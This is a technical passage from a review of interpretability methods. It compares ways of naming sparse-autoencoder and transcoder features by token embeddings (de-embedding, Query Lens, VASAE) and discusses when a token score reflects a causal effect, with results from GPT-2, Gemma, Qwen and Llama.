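Dividing each score by the length of the embedding change changes the ranking. Suppose v is (1, 0.5) and the current token is A. Swapping A for B changes the embedding by (−1, 1), and swapping it for C changes it by (−2, 3). For both swaps, v predicts that the feature falls by 0.5. After division, B scores −0.35 and C scores −0.14, so C ranks higher. The division stops long embeddings from dominating the list, but the scores are no longer predicted changes in the feature.

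This is still a gradient, so it has the weakness described earlier, that a token swap is a large step. To test the lists, Lee and colleagues collected at least 20 texts that activate each feature, found the token with the highest activation in each text, and measured what share of those tokens was in the method's top 25. The table gives the average shares. The logit lens column uses the tokens that each feature promotes.

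| Model | Layers tested | Raw de-embedding | Logit lens | Query Lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | All 12 | 7.8% | 11.7% | 39.3% |
| Gemma-3-270M | 5, 9, 12, 15 | 0.7% | 2.1% | 21.8% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 7, 13, 17, 22 | 1.7% | 1.0% | 14.1% |
| Qwen-3-1.7B | 8, 13, 18, 23 | 1.9% | 3.6% | 21.7% |

Raw de-embedding does very badly here, partly because the Gemma and Qwen tests leave out the first layers, where raw token lists work best. The raw score is several times higher in GPT-2, where the tests include those layers. Even in GPT-2, the tokens a feature promotes were a better guide to what activates it than its raw de-embedding was. Changing a feature's activation and observing which logits rise did better still, at 31.5%.

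Scores for both raw de-embedding and Query Lens fell with depth, while the relative advantage of Query Lens grew. This fits the idea that later features depend more on the sublayers and are harder to summarise in a single list.

For transcoders trained on three sizes of Qwen-3, Query Lens raised the share from 0.2% to 14.5% in the smallest model, from 0.7% to 14.6% in the middle one, and from 5.2% to 11.1% in the largest.

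Query Lens makes some of the lists much more coherent. For one feature in a late layer of GPT-2 small, raw de-embedding gives `stuff`, `grain`, `issance` and `banks`, while Query Lens gives `Food`, `grocery`, `famine` and `culinary`. The average improvement was small, though. GPT-5-nano, a small language model used as a judge, rated the coherence of GPT-2's lists 4.0 out of 10 for Query Lens and 3.0 for raw de-embedding. Query Lens had found five times as many of the activating tokens, so coherence is evidently a crude guide to accuracy.

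The test checks only tokens that appear in texts where the feature fires strongly, so it can't confirm surprising rare tokens like the Hindi character in GELU-1L. Any token list would also score low for a feature that responds to context, so 39.3% may not be far from the best possible result for GPT-2.

### How much the context changes the list

Lee and colleagues compute the gradients on a sample of 32,768 tokens of text, then produce one list per feature. In GPT-2 small, lists from three separate samples were very similar. On average, 85% of the tokens that appeared in any of the three lists appeared in all of them. The lists can still describe individual texts badly, because they are based on averages over many texts.

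They measured how much the gradient vectors vary between texts for the output version of the method, which follows a feature forward to the logits. In Gemma-3-1B, variation accounted for 20% of the vectors' average squared length for features in layer 22, close to the output, and 89% for features in layer 7, where the mean vector accounts for only the remaining 11%. For input lists, the path back to the input is longest for features in late layers, so the vectors for those features probably vary most.

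Including every sublayer can make the scores worse. For layer 7, the full gradient found 4.6% of the promoted tokens, compared with 1.0% for the plain logit lens, but for layer 22 it found only 15.6%, compared with 18.3%. Over the short distance from layer 22 to the output, the extra terms added more noise than information. If the same holds at the input end, raw de-embedding could do better than Query Lens in the first layer or two, but the published averages combine those layers with others.

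A compromise is to keep only the terms that pass through at most one sublayer, I + Σ_k J_k. For output lists, this did as well as the full product in layers 7 and 13 and better in layers 17 and 22, with much less variation between texts. Choosing the best of the three versions for each feature would have raised the scores further, so no single version is best for every feature in a layer.

### Training features to lie near token embeddings

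The methods so far take the features as given. VASAE, the method of Zhang and colleagues mentioned earlier, changes the features themselves so that each one gets a token as its name. It minimises

reconstruction error − λ × (1/n) Σ_i max_t cos(d_i, e_t),

where d_i is the decoder vector of feature i, n is the number of features and λ sets how strongly training pulls the decoder vectors towards token embeddings. The nearest token can change during training.

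| Model and layer | Decoder vectors with a cosine of at least 0.8 to some embedding |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, layers 0–10 | 89–94% |
| GPT-2 small, layer 11 | 68.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 0 | 92.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 15 | Lower than in layer 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 31 | Unstable |

Llama needed a λ fifty times as large as GPT-2's to reach these figures. Zhang and colleagues suggest that residual streams in early layers are closer to the embeddings, which would make the anchoring easier there. They also note that Llama's output matrix differs from its embedding matrix, so the unembedding might be a better source of names in later layers.

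In GPT-2 small, the decoder vectors of ordinary SAEs typically had a cosine of only 0.1 to 0.2 with their nearest token embedding. The best match for a random direction would be about 0.15, by the calculation in an earlier section, so by this measure ordinary decoder vectors are hardly closer to tokens than random directions are. The encoder vectors may be closer.

The high alignment in GPT-2 may overstate how far the residual stream consists of token directions. Each dictionary has 50,257 features, and at most 32 are active at a time. If some features almost never fire, training can move them onto token embeddings without affecting the reconstruction. The percentages count all features equally, however often they fire. Fixing every decoder vector to an embedding reduced the variance explained in GPT-2 from 0.965 to −0.434, which is worse than predicting the average vector every time.

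For a sentence about a café on Baker Street, the names of active features in GPT-2's early and middle layers included `located`, `Street` and `corner`. In Llama, the names were similar at layer 0, less consistent at layer 15 and mostly unstable at layer 31. These are single examples, and the display showed only aligned features that were unusually active at each position.

A VASAE name also isn't a token score in the de-embedding sense, because it comes from the decoder vector. Zhang and colleagues call the name a starting point for inspection. They say that finding a feature's role in a computation requires circuit-level evidence, such as the effects of removing the feature or patching the paths that lead to it.

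## When a token score is a causal contribution

De-embedding uses only a model's weights, but people read its scores as predictions that putting a token at a given position in a text will raise the feature's activation. Whether such a prediction holds depends on what else in the input changes along with the token.

### Direct and total effects

Suppose a feature f reads the residual stream x_l in layer l at a position where the text has token u, and we replace u with another token t. The total effect is the change in f · x_l when the whole model runs again on the new text. The direct effect is the change in f · x_l when t's embedding replaces u's in the residual stream but every attention and MLP output keeps its value from the original text.

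On the direct path, the stream changes from x_l to x_l − e_u + e_t. The direct effect is therefore

f · (x_l − e_u + e_t) − f · x_l = f · e_t − f · e_u,

which is the difference between two token scores. This holds at any depth. If the feature has a bias, it cancels, and if the feature reads the normalised stream with a fixed divisor σ, the difference is divided by σ. The total effect also includes the response of the sublayers in between:

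total effect = f · e_t − f · e_u + Σ_{k<l} (f · Δa_k + f · Δm_k),

where Δa_k and Δm_k are the changes in the outputs of layer k's attention and MLP at that position.

Path patching measures the direct effect by experiment. If a feature is linear in the stream and the divisor is fixed, the experiment must agree with the token scores, so it can't provide new information. The patches with `corro` and `VERY` were informative only because that feature comes after an MLP.

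### A positive direct effect with a negative total effect

In the toy vocabulary, with f = (1, 0.5), token A = (2, 0) scores 2 and token B = (1, 1) scores 1.5. Suppose the feature reads the stream as it enters the third layer, and only one neuron, in the second layer's MLP, writes anything before then. Its activation is ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 0.5), and it adds that amount times (−1, 0) to the stream. The activation is 1.5 at A and 0 at B.

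| Source | With token B | With token A | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token embedding | 1.5 | 2 | +0.5 |
| Second layer's MLP | 0 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Total | 1.5 | 0.5 | −1 |

Replacing B with A has a direct effect of +0.5 and a total effect of −1. If the feature's bias is −1, the replacement switches the feature off, even though A has the higher token score. Path patching on the direct path would confirm the score but be misleading about the effect of editing the text.

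### The conditions for a causal reading

A single token score isn't the effect of replacing one token with another. It is the effect of replacing a zero vector with the token's embedding, and no token has a zero embedding. In a model with position vectors, such as GPT-2, the model's behaviour doesn't even determine the score. One could add the same vector c to every token embedding and subtract it from every position vector. The stream would be the same on every text, but every token score would change by f · c. (With tied embeddings, all the logits at a position would also shift by the same amount, which the softmax ignores.)

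This change preserves the differences between scores, but not the sign or size of a single score. Dunefsky and colleagues call each score a direct effect without naming a comparison token. The average token is a reasonable default, and using it means subtracting the mean score from every score. The choice of comparison token doesn't affect the ranking, but it determines which tokens count as raising the feature and which as lowering it.

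The activation threshold is a separate problem. If a feature's value before the ReLU is −2, replacing a token with one that scores 1.5 higher leaves the activation at zero. If the value is 1, the same replacement raises the activation by 1.5. *TopK* SAEs have no fixed threshold. They keep only the k features with the highest values, so a new token can raise a feature's value and still switch it off by raising k other features above it.

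Normalisation adds a second term to the direct effect. Let σ be the old divisor, σ′ the new one and Δ = e_t − e_u. The normalised score then changes by

(f · Δ) / σ′ + (f · x) × (1/σ′ − 1/σ).

The second term rescales the input the feature was already receiving. When the stream consists only of the token embedding, replacing B with A changes the divisor from 1 to 1.41. The two terms are 0.35 and −0.44, so the score falls by 0.09. With a fixed divisor, it would rise by 0.5.

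This problem usually shrinks with depth. If the embedding is a tenth as long as the residual-stream vector and at right angles to the rest of it, swapping in a token whose embedding is twice as long raises the divisor by only about 1.5%. The fixed divisor is therefore most accurate in late layers, where the direct path tends to matter least.

Attention can't alter the direct effect, which holds every head's output fixed. But it can alter the total effect and make an OV list a poor guide to what happens when a token is replaced. Suppose a head gives 40% of its attention to a token with an OV score of 1 and 60% to a token with an OV score of 2. The head then adds 1.6 to the feature. Replacing the first token with one that scores 1.5 should add another 0.2 if the attention weights stay the same. But if the new token attracts 90% of the attention, the head adds only 1.55, less than before the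 replacement, because attention has moved away from the token that scores 2.

### The attention behind the `'t` feature

For the `'t` feature in GELU-1L, attention's attribution was only 0.34, but replacing the attention output with one from a prompt where the feature doesn't fire (a resample ablation) changed the activation by 1.12. The researchers had picked this feature because it seemed not to depend on context. An SAE audit had suggested that it fires strongly on one token and on almost every occurrence of that token.

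The researchers offered nonlinear effects in the MLP as one possible explanation for the gap, and said it was too early to tell what attention does for the feature.

The numbers could also differ because the 0.34 compares attention's contribution with zero, while the 1.12 compares the attention outputs of two texts. If the replacement output contributed −0.78 along the same gradient, the linear estimate would be 0.34 + 0.78 = 1.12, and nonlinearity wouldn't be needed to explain the gap. Checking this takes one more dot product, which the case study doesn't report.

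The result shows that a small attribution does not imply that attention is irrelevant. It comes from a single comparison, however, and attribution agreed well with zero ablation for this feature when the researchers differentiated through LayerNorm. The result also does not contradict the direct list, because token scores describe the effect of changing the token with attention fixed, and here attention changed while the token stayed fixed.

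The audit was also a weak test of that conclusion. Because `'t` almost always follows one of the same few words, attention could contribute a similar amount every time.

### Weight-based estimates against path patching

Dunefsky and Cohan compared a weight-based estimate of each attention head's importance with path patching in GPT-Neo-1.3B, which has 24 layers of 16 heads. They studied how the model chooses between "she" and "he" after a name, and between "her" and "him". For each of the 384 heads, they pulled the difference between the two logits back through the OV circuit and used the length of the resulting vector as the estimate. They ran the model once per pair of pronouns to estimate the LayerNorm gradients. They then patched each head on pairs of prompts with male and female names and measured the average change in the logit difference.

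| Head | Vector length, she/he | Patching effect, she/he | Vector length, her/him | Patching effect, her/him |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 17, head 14 | 236.2 | 5.004 | 159.2 | 2.949 |
| Layer 13, head 11 | 186.4 | 3.050 | 145.0 | 1.885 |
| Layer 15, head 13 | 145.4 | 1.199 | 112.3 | 1.863 |
| Layer 18, head 11 | 237.3 | Not in the top four | 157.0 | Not in the top four |

These four heads had the longest vectors for both pairs of pronouns, and three of them were also among the four with the largest patching effects. The chance that two random sets of four heads would share at least three is less than 1 in 500,000, so the estimate is very good at finding heads with large patching effects.

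The method is much worse at showing how much the heads matter. For "she" and "he", head 11 in layer 18 had the longest vector, but its effect was smaller than the fourth-largest, which was 0.584. That is less than an eighth of the effect of head 14 in layer 17, whose vector was almost as long. Dunefsky and Cohan suggest this may be because their method ignores the QK circuit. A long vector also shows only that a head would write a lot if its input pointed in the right direction, but the input may not point that way on these prompts.

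This comparison concerns heads, not tokens. The equivalent test of de-embedding would compare token scores with the effects of replacing tokens.

### Guessing what a feature does without seeing the text

The blind case studies by Dunefsky and colleagues test explanations rather than effect sizes. The researchers drew features at random from their layer-8 transcoder for GPT-2 small. The text of the prompts was hidden, so they could refer to tokens only by number, but they could still compute activations and trace circuits on those prompts. They could also use anything that depends only on the weights, including de-embeddings. These rules guard against confirmation bias, because someone who has read the activating texts may follow only the paths that fit those texts.

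A restricted version also prohibited checking which first-layer features were active on a prompt. The paper's main text reports nine case studies in one place and eight in another, six of them restricted. Its appendix lists nine, seven of them restricted.

| Feature | Version | Guess | What the activating texts showed | Researchers' verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 355 | Blind | Semicolons in academic citations | The same | Success |
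| 1447 | Restricted | The token "All" | The same | Success |
| 6569 | Restricted | Something told or said in an interview | The same | Success |
| 4911 | Restricted | "Though" or "although" at the start of a clause | The same | Success |
| 6414 | Restricted | Largely uninterpretable, sometimes Cyrillic text | The same | Success |
| 235 | Blind | Past-tense synonyms of "to catch" | Forms of "caught" | Mostly a success |
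| 2725 | Restricted | Not offering or providing things, perhaps in legal language | Not offering or providing things in general | Mostly a success |
| 479 | Restricted | Phrases like "with a total estimated" | A broader feature of the local context | Failure |
| 9030 | Restricted | "Biology" as a subject of study | Scientific subjects such as chemistry, psychology and economics | Failure |

Five successes, two partial successes and two failures are a good result for guesses made without seeing the text. But the sample is small. With five successes out of nine, a 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 21% to 86%. The researchers also graded their own guesses, and one of the successes was the correct prediction that a feature would be hard to interpret.

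The wrong guesses were usually too narrow or too broad. The guess for feature 9030 covered one member of a category and missed the rest. For feature 235, the first-layer lists contained both "caught" and "captured", so the guess included synonyms that never appeared in the activating texts. The guess for feature 479 fitted many of the texts that activated it most strongly but failed on many of those that activated it more weakly.

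A second hidden prompt for the semicolon feature led to the same kinds of first-layer features as the one described earlier, though the years contributed through a different head. It also led to a feature whose list included `Accessed`, `Neuroscience` and `Springer`. When the researchers finally read the activating texts, they noticed that many had a comma before the year, which their circuits had never shown. So they ran the model with and without the comma, then repeated the test with transcoders in place of all the earlier MLPs.

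| Prompt | Original model | With transcoders |
|---|---|---|
| "(Leisman, 1976;" | 12.48 | 4.86 |
| "(Leisman 1976;" | 12.13 | 4.91 |

The comma makes little difference, which supports the guess. But with transcoders, the feature reaches only about 40% of its original activation. The researchers traced circuits made of transcoder features, so the tokens in those circuits can be right even if the estimates of how much they contribute are wrong.

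The "caught" feature shows a larger discrepancy. In the original model, its activation was 19.97 on "He was caught" and 0.81 on "He caught the ball". With transcoders, the activations were 16.45 and 9.00, so the transcoders missed much of the distinction. Token scores can't capture it because it depends on context, and `caught` has the same score in both prompts. The researchers found a clue like those found in the first layer only later, when they traced contributions from "was" through a head in layer 1.

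A correct guess is therefore stronger evidence for the explanation than for any particular score. The guess "semicolons in citations" depended on the right tokens being near the top of a few lists and on circuits traced through particular prompts. It would have been the same if every contribution had been half or twice as large. The lists belonged to first-layer features connected to the layer-8 feature, so the correct guesses don't show that projecting a layer-8 encoder vector directly onto the embeddings would have worked.

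### What triggers a feature and what it causes

A feature can have a clear trigger and an unrelated effect. The `'t` feature responds to contractions, but the tokens it promotes most are `s` and punctuation followed by a quotation mark. The dictionary feature in GELU-2L responds to an opening quotation mark and promotes `Male` and `Female`. Switching off either feature would show its effect, but not which tokens trigger it.

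This is why the ablations by Liu and Deng don't validate de-embedding, although they are strong evidence about what the features write. Ablating features with coherent lists changed the top token's logit by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer. Ablating the controls, which fired at the same positions and had decoder vectors of nearly the same length, changed it by a median of 0.02 to 0.13.

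Encoder and decoder vectors differ enough that testing one may not substitute for testing the other. Their average cosine similarity in Gemma-2-9B is about 0.8, but it drops to around 0.55 in the early layers, and it is lower still in Llama-3.1-8B. The substitution would be least reliable in the early layers, where de-embedding is most useful. The Llama ablations also began at layer 16, well past the layers where Liu and Deng found many coherent input lists.

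Some features may matter to the model mainly because they direct attention, an effect that neither de-embedding nor the logit lens would reveal. Liu and Deng looked for features that, judging by the weights, would make at least one head in the next layer concentrate over 95% of its attention on ten other features. They found that about 54% of features in Gemma-2-9B did this, compared with 10% in Llama-3.1-8B. In at least 93% of pairs at every layer tested, removing such a feature changed the head's attention more than removing a matched control did.

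### Readable features in random transformers

SAEs can find token features even in a model with random weights. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* compares SAEs for trained Pythia models (70 million to 6.9 billion parameters) with SAEs for randomised versions of the same models. Some versions had entirely random weights, and one kept the trained embeddings but randomised everything else. The control was a trained model that received a new random vector each time a token occurred, so no token had a consistent embedding.

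A language model wrote an explanation for each of 100 features per SAE, then used it to judge which highlighted tokens had activated the feature. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The gap between trained and random was wider in the smaller models, and the paper cites earlier work in which such scores separated trained from random one-layer transformers, so the result may not hold for a model as small as GELU-1L.

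The control helps explain why random models do so well. Even with random weights, a token always starts from the same vector, and the residual connections carry that vector through every layer, so an SAE can learn features for common tokens. A token's direct effect on such a feature would be real, and the difference between two token scores would measure it correctly. But training didn't create the feature, and a model with random weights can't use it to predict text well.

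A readable token feature thus shows only that the residual stream carries information about the token. Showing that the model uses this information requires interventions like those of Liu and Deng.

A list of related tokens is somewhat stronger evidence of learning than a single token. If the embeddings were random, `kowski` and `owsky` would appear together only by chance. But the relationship could come entirely from the trained embeddings. De-embedding features from the version with trained embeddings and random layers would show how often this happens.

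The shift described earlier, in which features in deeper layers respond to a wider range of tokens, occurred in the trained models but not in the random ones. The clearest sign of learned computation was therefore a shift away from the features that token lists describe best.

### Testing every token at every layer

The decisive test would replace a token with every other token in the vocabulary, in many real texts, and compare each token score with the direct and total effects on features at every layer. Computing the direct effect on features that read the stream takes no extra runs of the model, even with the correct divisor for each token. For features after an MLP, such as those in the case studies, it takes one pass through that MLP per token. Computing the total effect requires running the model.

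The researchers who did the case studies noted that path patching could replace de-embedding in this way, but warned that a run for every vocabulary token might take too much compute in larger models. In a small model, the compute needed is modest. If the replaced token comes last, the model can reuse its computations for the earlier positions, so each replacement takes about as much compute as processing one token. Testing all 50,257 GPT-2 tokens at the end of 100 texts would take about 5 million replacements, each giving the activations of features in all layers. For comparison, Dunefsky and colleagues trained their transcoders on 60 million tokens.

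Replacing an earlier token takes more compute, because the model has to recompute every position after it. For large models, one could test only a sample of tokens. The sample should include tokens from the middle and bottom of each list, since checking only the top can't reveal tokens that are ranked too low.

Several of the methods described earlier already do part of this test.

| Work | Tokens tested | Context | What it measures |
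|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 note on positional features | All | None needed | Exact activations before the first attention sublayer |
| Dooms and Wilhelm | All | Start marker only | Activations after all earlier layers have run |
| *Circuit Insights* | Candidates from the weights | None | Whether a token activates the feature |
| *From Input to Output* | Candidates chosen by an agent | Short templates | Activations after all earlier layers have run |
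| Lee and colleagues | All | Sampled texts | A gradient estimate of the total effect |

None of these separates the direct effect from the total effect for every token in real texts. The lone-token runs by Dooms and Wilhelm come closest. Repeating them with a few dozen ordinary prefixes instead of only a start marker would show how much the ranking depends on context. Subtracting the direct effect from each result would show how much of a token's influence comes from the layers in between.

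The results should be reported separately for each layer and for texts where the feature is active or inactive, because an average could hide a failure in either group. A rank correlation would show whether the list orders the tokens correctly, but not whether the scores have the right size. Checking their size would require comparing the predicted and measured changes before the activation threshold is applied.
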